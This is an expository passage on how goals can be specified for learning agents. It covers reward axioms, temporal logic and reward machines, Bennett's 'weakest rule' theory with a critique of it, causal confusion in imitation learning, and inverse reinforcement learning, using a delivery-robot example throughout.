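The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in their theory of utility. Bowling and colleagues proved, in a theorem that they also formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, that a preference satisfies all five if and only if there are a utility u, a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

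u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, and better prospects have higher expected utility. The discount may differ from step to step.

The first four axioms already guarantee some reward, namely the change in utility that each new step brings. But that reward may depend on the whole history, so whoever gives it out must remember every earlier step. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. Under it, a shared first step can weaken or erase a preference about what follows, but can't reverse it. The manager's preferences about the carpets violate this axiom, because the manager prefers the right corridor in the afternoon after a morning trip on the left, and the left corridor after a morning trip on the right.

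Other ordinary requests break other axioms. Suppose the manager wants the fastest deliveries possible as long as the robot scratches a wall on no more than 10% of trips. Policy A scratches a wall on 10% of trips. Policy B is faster but scratches one on 20%, so the manager prefers A. Now mix each of them half and half with a slow policy that never scratches anything. The rates fall to 5% and 10%, both within the limit, so the manager prefers the mixture with B because it is faster, and this reversal violates independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to completeness because accepting the reward hypothesis means denying that any goals are incomparable, as some philosophers think justice and mercy are.

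Someone who wants to look after the carpets has a goal that breaks the axioms. A defender of the axioms can call this goal incoherent, but that seems too harsh. Bowling and colleagues' theorem identifies the goals for which the hypothesis holds, but we still have to ask whether people's actual goals are among them.

Skalse and Abate found three large classes of goals that mostly can't be expressed as a reward. Their standard is demanding. A reward has to rank all policies correctly, not just put the right one on top, because training rarely finds the best policy and the ranking of the others therefore matters. The first class involves several objectives. A single reward can only express a weighted sum of them, and can't express "make the worse of the two results as good as possible" except in special cases. The second class involves risk. Somebody might prefer a sure return of 5 to an even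 chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, the returns of one are the returns of the other, rescaled and shifted. This rules out the usual method in economics of making an agent cautious by bending its utility curve.

Their third class, *modal* tasks, depends on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. For example, the robot must always be able to get back to its charger, whether or not it goes there. For any one office, the manager can list the places from which the robot can reach the charger and penalise it for leaving them. If somebody locks a door, the list is out of date and the reward no longer matches the request. Skalse and Abate proved that some ordinary reward matches a modal task in each environment, but no single ordinary reward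 matches it in all of them, unless the task didn't really depend on what was possible. The list of places is a proxy for the request, much as desk 4 is a proxy for Dana.

Using several rewards instead of one helps with some of these tasks. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a combination of rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies, where each policy always takes the same action in a given state. The manager could count left trips and right trips separately and require a minimum of each.

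### Temporal logic and reward machines

*Linear temporal logic* lets the manager write conditions on a whole run. It adds four operators to ordinary logic: next (○), always (□), eventually (◇) and until (U). Some of the manager's requests then become short formulas:

- Dana gets the parcel at some point: ◇ has(Dana, parcel);
- Dana gets it before noon: ¬noon U has(Dana, parcel);
- the robot never scratches a wall: □ ¬scratch;
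- the robot alternates corridors, with one time step per trip: □(left → ○ right) ∧ □(right → ○ left).

The formula is the goal, and any policy that makes it likely to come true is a means. The last formula captures the request about the carpets, which no Markov reward could express in the two-state version. But a formula can only be true or false of a run. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in an environment without chance, a formula therefore can't rank three deterministic policies strictly from best to worst, as a reward easily can. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a delivery next year satisfies the first formula as well as one this morning. Linear temporal logic can't express the request about the charger either, because its formulas describe only what happens. Skalse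 and Abate note that a related language, computation tree logic, can express many statements about what is possible.

A *reward machine* keeps the numbers and adds a small memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from the observation that people usually have to program a reward function anyway, so they may as well show the program to the learner. The machine has a finite set of states and moves between them when certain events occur. For the delivery task, it could have these transitions:

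- from "waiting" to "carrying" when the robot picks up the parcel, with reward 0;
- from "carrying" to "done" when Dana takes the parcel, with reward 1;
- from "carrying" to "failed" when the clock reaches noon, with reward 0.

The definition in *RM-VLM* (2026), a study of how to build such machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, shows that a reward that depends on history becomes Markov again if we count the machine's state, which acts as memory, as part of the situation. For the carpets, the machine only needs to record the last corridor and give a reward of 1 when the robot takes the other one. So adding a little detail to the description of the world can make it easy to express a request that no reward could express before.

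Toro Icarte and colleagues found that learners with access to the reward machine need less experience and end up with better policies. However, whoever writes the machine chooses its stages, and these can still prescribe a particular means. If the manager adds a stage for passing through the left corridor, a robot that goes round the trolley never receives the reward.

A finite machine also can't count without limit, so it can't check that the robot brings back as many signed parcels as it took out when that number has no upper limit. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack to the machine, which is enough for that check. Machines with two or more counters can express far more, but learning with them can take much more computation. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds counting and conditions that depend on earlier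 observations, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) allows for noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes another recent extension, first-order reward machines, which can express conditions on whole sets of objects, such as every parcel with an urgent label.

No notation is best overall. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 of them, pair by pair, for policies that depend only on the current state. Reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express an ordering of policies that the other can't. The most expressive notations can rank policies in almost any way, but nobody has a practical general method for training a machine on them.

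### Whether a reward can include its reason

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward to a sentence. The reward's meaning is the ordering of policies it produces, so a value of 4.3 means nothing by itself, and two rewards that produce the same ordering mean the same thing. On this account, the reason for a goal is not part of its meaning. One manager may want Dana to have the parcel because a courier leaves at noon, and another because Dana enjoys the robot's visits. If both managers give a reward of 1 when Dana takes the parcel, they have written the same reward, and what a robot learns from it cannot depend on which manager wrote it.

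A natural reply is that the first manager rewarded the wrong thing. The manager could instead give 1 if Dana's team signs the papers before noon. This reward also works when Dana is on leave, because handing the parcel to a teammate earns 1 and bringing it back earns nothing. The original rationale is now the goal. If the papers might be confidential, the manager can subtract something for showing them to the wrong person. In principle, the manager could keep refining the reward until it ranked every possible history correctly, and a robot that maximised it would never need a separate rationale.

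This reply is correct about a finished reward, but the manager is unlikely to finish it, because each improvement raises another "why". If the client cancels the contract overnight, the new reward function still rewards collecting signatures that nobody needs. To complete the ranking, the manager would have to settle cases nobody has thought of and write them all down without mistakes. A rationale is far shorter because it leaves those cases to whoever understands it.

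Even a richer reward may not show the learner what the goal is. Bowling and colleagues allow a reward to depend on things that the designer observes and the agent does not, so the robot might receive a reward of 1 at noon without ever seeing a signature. And if the team signed the papers on every training run, the robot received this reward on exactly the same runs as it would have received the reward for reaching Dana.

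## Tasks as sets of rules and the weakest correct rule

Working at the Australian National University, Michael Timothy Bennett proposed that a learner should choose the rule that rules out the least while getting every example right. *Intensional Artificial Intelligence* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021) presented such rules as the purpose of a task. Bennett later built a mathematical theory around them, with a proof that they are the most likely to hold in new situations. The account of purpose fails on some simple cases and the original proof has a gap, but an experiment on small arithmetic tables gives the idea some support.

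### A list of answers or the rules behind it

Bennett and Maruyama describe the world through the states that a machine's sensors and memory can be in, and treat each state as a set of answers to yes-or-no questions. A task then has two parts:

- *situations*, which are incomplete descriptions, such as "Dana is at desk 4 and the parcel starts in the mail room";
- *goal states*, which complete those descriptions acceptably, for instance by adding "and the parcel ends at desk 4".

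The agent receives a situation, adds something to the description, and succeeds if the result is a goal state.

There are two extreme ways of knowing which completions are correct. The *extensional solution* lists all of them, joined by "or". The *intensional solution* gives only the rules that decide what belongs on the list, built from the weakest, most general statements that suffice. The names come from the philosophical distinction between extension and intension. Bennett and Maruyama's main example is chess, which we could define by listing every legal game or by giving the rules. They also consider a processor's instruction for adding two numbers. The extensional solution needs a separate entry for every pair of inputs, or 65,536 for 8-bit numbers, while the intensional solution is the logic of binary addition.

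An agent that learns the list is a *mimic*, and an agent that learns the rules is an *intentional agent*. A mimic with the whole list performs so much like an intentional agent that an observer could not tell them apart, but the two differ in how many examples they need. A teacher usually shows only a small sample of correct completions, and a mimic that stores the sample has no response to any other situation. An intentional agent may master the whole task by working out the rules from the sample. Bennett and Maruyama's example of a mimic is the early language model GPT-3, which solved x + 4 = 10 but answered 50,000 when asked to solve x + 40,000 = 100,000.

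The intentional agent loses its advantage if the correct completions follow no pattern. The weakest sufficient rules are then just a list of those completions, so both agents have to see every case. For other tasks, Bennett and Maruyama argue that an agent looking for the weakest rules learns at least as fast as any agent looking for stronger ones. In *Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task*, Bennett (2021) argues that an agent that always constructs intensional solutions would qualify as artificial general intelligence.

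### Whether the weakest rule is the purpose

Bennett and Maruyama's argument starts from how people talk about intentions. To intend something is to want the outcome of an action to have a certain quality, and people explain an intention by naming that quality. They don't explain the wish to win at chess by listing every winning game. An intensional solution names what the goal states have in common and leaves out anything that isn't needed to recognise them. An agent that pursues it therefore intends the purpose of the task and can give reasons for its decisions. Bennett and Maruyama accept that an agent might intend just to copy some actions, but think this is a less natural use of "intend".

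This is a good reason to think that a list of answers is not a purpose, but a weaker reason to think that the most general rule is one. The rules of chess determine which games are legal, but a player who knows only those rules has no reason to prefer winning to losing. Bennett and Maruyama make a similar point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which they think had a rationale for whether a sequence of moves was legal but nothing beyond correlation for whether it was good. We could define a second task whose goal states are won games, and its intensional solution would describe winning. But somebody has to choose that goal, and an intensional solution can at best state the goal they intended, without their rationale for choosing it.

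A learner that sees only some of the situations may not even get that far. Suppose the office has ten desks, so there are 100 combinations of where Dana sits and where the parcel ends up. In training, Dana always sits at desk 4, and the only correct outcome is the parcel at desk 4. At least three rules fit this training data.

| Rule | Combinations it allows | Where the parcel may go if Dana moves to desk 9 |
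|---|---|---|
| The parcel ends at desk 4 | 10 | Desk 4 |
| The parcel ends at Dana's desk | 10 | Desk 9 |
| If Dana is at desk 4, the parcel ends at desk 4 | 91 | Any desk |

The last rule allows all 90 combinations in which Dana sits somewhere else, plus the one correct combination from training. No weaker rule gets the training runs right, but a manager wouldn't want a robot that followed it. If the robot's language has no word for "if", the first two rules remain. They allow equally many combinations, so a preference for weak rules gives no basis for choosing between a robot that seeks the desk and one that seeks Dana.

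Procedures cause a similar problem. Bennett and Maruyama require the learned rule to pick out exactly the goal states in the sample. If the descriptions record which corridor the robot used, and every delivery in the sample went down the left one, a rule that also allowed the right corridor would be too weak, so the robot would have to treat the left corridor as part of the goal. The manager can prevent this by including deliveries through the right corridor, but has to realise beforehand that the corridor doesn't matter.

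### Weakness made exact

*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) replaced this informal account with exact definitions. The definitions start with *declarative programs*, each of which is either true or false in any given state of the world. "The light is on" could be one.

- A *vocabulary* is a finite set of programs.
- A *statement* is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true in the same state. Adding a program makes the statement more specific.
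- The *extension* of a statement x, written Z(x), is the set of all statements that contain every program in x, including x itself. The extension of a set of statements combines the extensions of its members.
- The *weakness* of a statement is the number of statements in its extension.
- A *task* has a set of situations S, which are statements, and a set D of correct decisions, which belong to Z(S).
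- A *model* of the task is a statement h that picks out exactly the correct decisions, so that Z(S) ∩ Z(h) = D.
- Task α is a *child* of task ω, and ω is a *parent* of α, if ω includes all of α's situations and at least one more, and all of α's correct decisions.

"Extension" here means a set of statements, not, as usual, the things a term applies to. The examples given to a learner make up a child task, and the full task is one of its parents. The learner chooses a model of the child, and it *generalises* if the same statement is also a model of the parent. Bennett's later papers call situations "inputs", decisions "outputs" and models "correct policies".

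The usual alternative is to choose the shortest hypothesis that fits, a version of Ockham's razor called *minimum description length*. But short statements aren't always weak. Bennett's example is "all things are blue crabs", which is simple but rules out almost everything. A long and complicated utterance may also assert nothing. Bennett's own razor is "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

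The main theorem assumes that all tasks are equally probable. Let n be the number of statements outside Z(S) for the child task, and let k be the number of those that belong to Z(h). Bennett's formula for the probability that h generalises to an unknown parent is

2ᵏ / 2ⁿ.

The n statements are decisions that can come up only in new situations. A larger task might count any selection of them as correct, so there are 2ⁿ possible selections, and h permits every decision in 2ᵏ of them. All models of the child task permit the same decisions inside Z(S), so a weaker model must have a larger k. Bennett concludes that choosing the weakest model is necessary and sufficient to maximise the chance of generalising.

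### A check with two programs

A vocabulary of two programs is small enough to check this by hand. Let a be "the robot holds a parcel" and b be "its warning light is on". The four statements are the empty one, {a}, {b} and {a, b}. The child task has one situation, {a}, and one correct decision, {a, b}, so a robot that holds a parcel must have its light on. Only {b}, which has a weakness of 2, and {a, b}, which has a weakness of 1, pick out that decision and nothing else.

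The extension of the situation contains {a} and {a, b}, but not the empty statement or {b}. Of these two excluded statements, the extension of {b} contains only {b}, and the extension of {a, b} contains neither. By the formula, {b} generalises with probability 2/4 and {a, b} with probability 1/4.

Counting the parent tasks one by one gives a tie instead, because the models {b} and {a, b} are each right for one parent. This count doesn't appear in Bennett's paper, but it uses only the paper's definitions. Suppose the parent adds the situation {b}, in which the light is on and nothing is known about a parcel. The model {b} permits the robot to leave things as they are or to pick up a parcel, so it is a model only of the parent in which both are correct. The model {a, b} permits only picking up a parcel, so it is a model only of the parent in which that is the one correct choice.

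The same happens for all six of the larger sets of situations that the vocabulary allows. For each set of situations, a model permits one set of decisions, and it is correct only for the task in which exactly those decisions are correct. Each model is therefore correct for six parent tasks. This reasoning applies to a vocabulary of any size. If all tasks are equally probable, every model of a child task has the same chance of generalising, however weak or strong it is.

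The formula gives the chance that a model permits every correct decision, no matter how many wrong ones it also permits. A larger task could count neither of the two outside statements as correct, only the empty one, only {b}, or both. The model {b} permits all the correct decisions in two of these four cases, and {a, b} does so in one, so their chances are 2/4 and 1/4. Bennett's definition of a model also requires it to exclude the wrong decisions, and the formula does not account for this. The argument that weakness is necessary has the same gap, because it shows that a model can be too strong to generalise but does not consider that it can also be too weak.

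Earlier theory would lead us to expect a tie. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*. If every possible target is equally probable, all learning methods have the same average error on cases outside the training data, because the examples carry no information about those cases. Any preference that helps a learner on some tasks must hurt it on others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports a related limit for neural networks that fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well. It quotes Shamir's 2022 observation that this success on one learning problem rules it out on others.

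### Later proofs and a published objection

*Optimal Policy Is Weakest Policy*, a later paper by Bennett, acknowledges flaws in the formal presentation that "undermine the optimality claims" and offers alternative proofs. *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (Bennett, 2025) still makes the original claim that maximising weakness is necessary and sufficient.

Bennett (2026), in *Regret Is Weighted Forgetting*, uses a definition of generalising under which the formula is right. A policy now generalises if none of the unseen outputs it omits turns out to be relevant. If each unseen output u becomes relevant independently with probability r(u), then

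P(the policy generalises) = the product of 1 − r(u) over all the unseen outputs u that it omits.

In the example with two programs, {b} omits one unseen output and {a, b} omits two. If each omitted output has an even chance of becoming relevant, the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, the same as before. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) states the result for "exchangeable unseen requirements", meaning that the probability of a set of requirements depends only on how many it contains.

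This theorem holds, but mostly because of the new definition. Under that definition, a learner can fail only by ruling out something it needs, never by allowing something harmful, so it should rule out as little as possible. In the office with ten desks, the best choice would be the rule that allows 91 combinations and lets the robot leave the parcel anywhere once Dana has moved, even though the manager would count that as a failure.

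Bennett's 2026 version also covers outputs that aren't equally likely to matter. Each output u gets a weight of −log(1 − r(u)), where r(u) is the probability that it will matter, and the best policy is the one that allows outputs with the greatest total weight. A robot might then favour policies that allow a delivery to Dana's new desk over policies that allow one to the car park, because the desk delivery is more likely to be needed. This is sensible, but the robot must already have a good idea of what deliveries are for to assign those probabilities, since the weakness measure only adds up the resulting weights.

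Simmons (2024) raises a separate objection in *A Reply to “Is Complexity An Illusion?”*, which describes a very simple task with no correct policy. The learner has to label a red box "red" and a blue box "blue". The vocabulary has four programs, two for the colours and two for the labels, which form 16 statements. Simmons checked all 16 and showed that none is a correct policy. A policy that contains the label "red" excludes the right answer for blue boxes. A policy with both labels excludes every answer that has only one, and a policy with neither fails to require the right label.

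A policy is a single statement, and a statement can't be conditional. Simmons suggests using a set of statements, one for each label. The 2021 proposal could accommodate this more easily, since it described intent as a small number of rules. The delivery robot has the same problem once Dana uses two desks, because its policy can't contain both "the parcel is at desk 4" and "the parcel is at desk 9". Adding the program "the parcel is where Dana is" to the vocabulary and using it to describe the correct outputs avoids the problem, but it also gives the robot the idea it was supposed to learn.

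### The arithmetic experiments

Bennett's 2023 paper also compares weak and short hypotheses on two small tasks, binary addition and binary multiplication. Each example is a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer. For instance, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 10 11 0101. Each operation has 16 such strings.

In each trial, Bennett's program chose one of the eight positions and deleted that bit from all the strings. The seven remaining bits were the situation, and the correct decision was to restore the missing bit. The program drew between 4 and 14 of the 16 examples at random, found a weakest model and a shortest model that fitted them, and used each to reconstruct the whole table. A model generalised only if its table contained all the correct strings and no others. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

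| Operation | Examples given, out of 16 | Weakest model generalised | Shortest model generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | .11 | .10 |
| Addition | 10 | .27 | .13 |
| Addition | 14 | .68 | .24 |
| Multiplication | 6 | .05 | .01 |
| Multiplication | 10 | .16 | .08 |
| Multiplication | 14 | .46 | .21 |

With 14 examples, the gap is much too large to be chance. The 95% margins of error are about .11 and .10 for addition, and .06 and .05 for multiplication. With six examples of addition, there is no real difference. Bennett reports that the weakest models generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. The figure of 5 comes from multiplication with six examples, where both methods nearly always failed.

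These results could hold without the theorem. Addition and multiplication are highly regular tasks, not a random sample of all possible tasks, so one preference can easily beat another on them even if the two tie on average over all tasks. For the same reason, the experiment can't fix the flaw in the proof. It is evidence that weak models suited arithmetic better than short ones in this set-up.

The comparison was also easy to win. With 14 examples, two bits remain unknown, and tossing a coin for each would complete the addition table correctly a quarter of the time. The shortest models scored .24, so in that test they did no better than guessing. Bennett measured length by the number of programs in a statement, and encoding the same rules another way could change which are shortest.

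The paper reports a second measure, the average share of the correct strings that a model's table contained. For addition with 14 examples, it was .98 for the weakest models and .91 for the shortest. This measure is less informative than the first, because a model that permitted every string would score 1.

The result also depends on which models the program could choose from. According to the paper, the possible statements covered every formula of propositional logic about the eight bits. But the weakest of those formulas that fits the examples excludes only the wrong answers to those examples and permits both 0 and 1 for the missing bit in every other case, so it could never reconstruct the table. Since the chosen models succeeded in 68% of trials, the program must have picked the weakest model from a narrower range, and whatever narrowed that range accounts for some of the success.

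DeepMind's Apperception Engine, a program that looks for rules behind sequences of observations, generalises well from few examples. Bennett attributes this to the weakness of its rules, since the engine considers only rules that hold for all objects of a kind. The engine's language is also tailored to the sequences it works on, and Bennett notes that the engine can't represent tasks that don't fit it.

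### Why short rules often work

If weakness matters and length doesn't, it is puzzling that people have done so well with Ockham's razor. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, offers an explanation in three steps:

1. Length depends on the vocabulary. If there is a program for every possible set of states, one program can replace any statement, so every rule can be equally short.
2. Real vocabularies are finite, so only some rules have short forms. Bennett (2025), in *How to Build Conscious Machines*, supports this step with the Bekenstein bound, a limit from physics on how much information a region of space can hold.
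3. Engineers design languages to be versatile, and natural selection favours adaptable organisms. Both processes tend to give short forms to weak rules.

On this account, short rules generalise well because they are usually weak, and their shortness itself does not help. Bennett compares this to the link between ambulance rides and deaths, which exists because serious injuries lead to both.

The first step is convincing, and Goodman's "grue" already showed that how simple a rule looks depends on the words we start with. The third step is plausible, but Bennett argues for it without testing it. The explanation predicts that people's actual languages give shorter forms to weaker rules, and it would be interesting to know whether they do.

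Weakness, as the 2024 paper defines it, also depends on how a rule is written. Suppose the vocabulary has only two programs, "the robot is in the left corridor" and "the robot is in a corridor". The statement containing only the first program has a weakness of 2, while the statement containing both has a weakness of 1, although the two are true in exactly the same states. Bennett's proof of the first step assumes that two different statements can have the same extension, but this is impossible. Each statement belongs to its own extension, so if two statements shared an extension, each would contain the other and they would be identical. Measuring weakness by the number of states in which a rule is true would avoid the problem. Under the 2024 definition, recoding a rule can change its weakness, although *The Wrong Razor* describes weakness as the quantity that survives every recoding.

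### Weakness in neural networks

In 2023, Bennett suggested that language models may make things up because training minimises prediction errors and does nothing to maximise weakness. This is hard to test because, as Bennett explains in the 2026 paper, a neural network's policy gives an output for every input. It leaves nothing open whose completions we could count, so its weakness is undefined. One possible solution is a hybrid in which a network sorts observations into a finite vocabulary and a separate program computes weakness using that vocabulary.

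For now, Bennett has tried two substitutes for weakness that act on a network's internal representation of its surroundings. One makes the network concentrate on distinctions that matter for its decisions. The other penalises it for storing more information than it needs, which is closer to minimum description length than to weakness. In preliminary experiments on four small tasks, including a maze and balancing a pole without seeing how fast it moves, neither substitute was best on every task. The first helped in the maze, where the hidden fact the network had to remember also determined which way to turn. The second helped when the network had more capacity than the task required.

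## Inferring a goal from observed behaviour

Training examples often come from a person with a goal, so a learner can try to infer that goal instead of looking for a rule that fits the examples. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A delivery robot that inferred the right reward from the manager's driving could find a way round a trolley, even if no recording showed how. But behaviour in a single environment always fits many different rewards. Watching the same person in other environments can narrow them down if the observer knows what kinds of mistakes the person makes.

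### How copying fails

Copying the expert's action in each situation is usually called *behavioural cloning*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, nobody else presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop for pedestrians. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives better.

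This mistake is called *causal confusion*, because the learner treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal it, since the expert was driving in those too. De Haan and colleagues showed this by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input in several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the learner with this extra information predicted held-out actions better but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which a network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions on average (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

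The remedy was to train one network that could act on any selection of the observed features, and then experiment to find the right selection. With 30 features, there are more than a billion selections. The learner either tried some of them and compared the total rewards, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the selections led to different actions. Trying selections took only tens of runs in two simple control tasks, and it brought performance in Pong back to the level of a learner without the misleading information. Asking the expert worked in the control tasks but not in the video games. The method also did worse when the features mixed relevant and irrelevant information, as raw camera images do.

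Later work has found other remedies, but no general one. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), agents that planned when choosing each action handled misleading information much better than agents that only imitated. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trained a robot arm to pass a cube from one gripper to another among six irrelevant cubes that never moved. A version designed to ignore irrelevant features succeeded in 82% to 96% of trials across six test conditions.

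*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on a misleading feature, as a persistent problem. Some driving policies learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and some robot policies ignore their instructions because the camera image is enough to predict the demonstrated action. Each case has needed either its own fix or the laborious process of repeatedly asking the expert. Some researchers instead blame *covariate shift*, in which an imitator's actions lead it into situations the expert never met. The two explanations are compatible, because a misleading feature does little harm until the situations change.

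More recordings of the same kind may not help. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, explain that separating causes from correlates takes either background knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions. Learning a reward instead of a policy doesn't avoid the problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which learners inferred a reward from people's choices between pairs of runs. The learners confused the true reward with something that accompanied it, even after many choices.

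### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent would do in every state can't work out its reward. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step, whatever happens. With a discount factor of 0.99, every policy has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so every policy is optimal and this reward fits any behaviour. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred one that made the observed actions much better than the alternatives, with a penalty for large rewards, as Amin and Singh explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). This excludes the constant reward in most cases, but the reward chosen may still not be the agent's actual reward.

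Other rewards differ from the true one in a more interesting way. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell published *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on how to give a learner extra rewards without changing what it should do. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. This is *potential-based shaping*, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

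The proof takes a few lines, given here as in Klassen's lecture slides on the paper (2016). Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

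This is the same equation as before, but with the shaped reward in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. The equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ gives the values of actions under the shaped reward. Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it changes the value of every action in state s by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

In the delivery robot example, γ is 0.9 and the run ends when Dana takes the parcel. The corridor has a potential of 5, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. The last column of the table shows a simpler bonus of 4.5 for entering the corridor, with no penalty for going back.

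| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Simple bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail room to corridor | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Corridor back to mail room | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Corridor to Dana, who takes the parcel | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| *Value of delivering directly* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| *Value of pacing back and forth for ever* | 0 | 0 | 23.7 |

Under the shaped reward, the robot's best policy is to deliver Dana's parcel straight away, because the penalty for going back exactly cancels the reward for entering the corridor. Someone who read the shaped reward might instead conclude that the robot's goal is to enter corridors and avoid giving Dana parcels. Under the simple bonus, the robot does best by pacing back and forth and never delivering anything. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998 in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away,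 so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies in every environment. In any particular environment, many other changes also preserve them.

### Which differences matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit different kinds of data, and compared this ambiguity with how much each use of the reward can tolerate. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same result, there is no need to know which one is right.

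An observer who wants to behave well in the same environment can tolerate a lot of ambiguity about the expert's goal. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never find that reward. But one of the main reasons to infer a goal is to act well when circumstances change, and then some of the ambiguity matters.

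| Difference from the true reward | Same environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward multiplied by the same positive number | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential-based shaping | Harmless | Harmless if the reward depends on the actual move |
| Reward shifted between possible results of one action, with the same average | Harmless | Harmful if the probabilities change |
| Different reward for situations that never arise | Harmless | Harmful if they arise |

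Potential-based shaping becomes harmful if the observer records the reward for each action rather than for the resulting move. In the example above, choosing the left corridor from the mail room would be worth 4.5 wherever the robot ends up. If a trolley blocks that corridor, the robot receives 4.5 each time it pushes against the trolley, for a total value of 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45. Delivering the parcel through the right corridor is worth only 0.9. The robot would therefore stay at the trolley, like the route-repeater, even though its reward explained the demonstrations perfectly.

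The next row of the table concerns chance. Suppose the left corridor gets the robot to Dana 90% of the time and to a locked door 10% of the time, while the right corridor gets it to Dana 80% of the time. If the true reward is 1 for reaching Dana and 0 otherwise, the left corridor is worth 0.9 and the right one 0.8. A different reward could give 0 for reaching Dana through the left corridor and 9 for reaching the locked door, with the right corridor still worth 0.8. The left corridor would still be worth 0.9, so both rewards produce the same behaviour. If the door is later locked half the time, the left corridor's true value falls to 0.5 and the robot should switch to the right one. Under the other reward, the left corridor's value rises to 4.5, so the robot would still take it.

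Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. When a change of environment alters the probable results of an action, the data may not constrain the average reward that the learned function gives for that action. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the resulting state. Rewards that depend only on the current state and action rule out the locked-door example, but they still have the problem with the trolley.

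The last row of the table shows the difference between the desk-seeker and the Dana-seeker, since no training run ended with the parcel at desk 4 and Dana somewhere else.

### Watching the same agent in other conditions

An observer who can change the environment can learn much more. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity comes from the choice of units and zero point, such as measuring a reward in dollars or cents. Experiments can't remove it and don't need to. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the agent hasn't faced a choice that would distinguish between the rewards that still fit its behaviour.

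In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. To test this, the observer could move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the agent then goes to y, y must be rewarding too. The observer can also use the distances to estimate how much the agent values y compared with x.

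Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can set up any environment on a given set of states can find the reward to any desired precision. The method has two stages:

1. Give the agent direct choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, to find the best state and the worst.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent.

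With 100 states, this takes 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 10 more to estimate the rewards of all the others to within a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst states' rewards. The agent must act optimally in every experiment, and its reward must depend only on the state. The reward also must not be constant, because an agent with a constant reward might do anything, including what an agent with a real goal would do.

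Few observers have this much control. Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which the observer could only add or remove walls in a 100-square maze with rewards of up to 10. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. They proved that a simple method for choosing a series of mazes comes close to the best possible. At each step, it picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most rewards.

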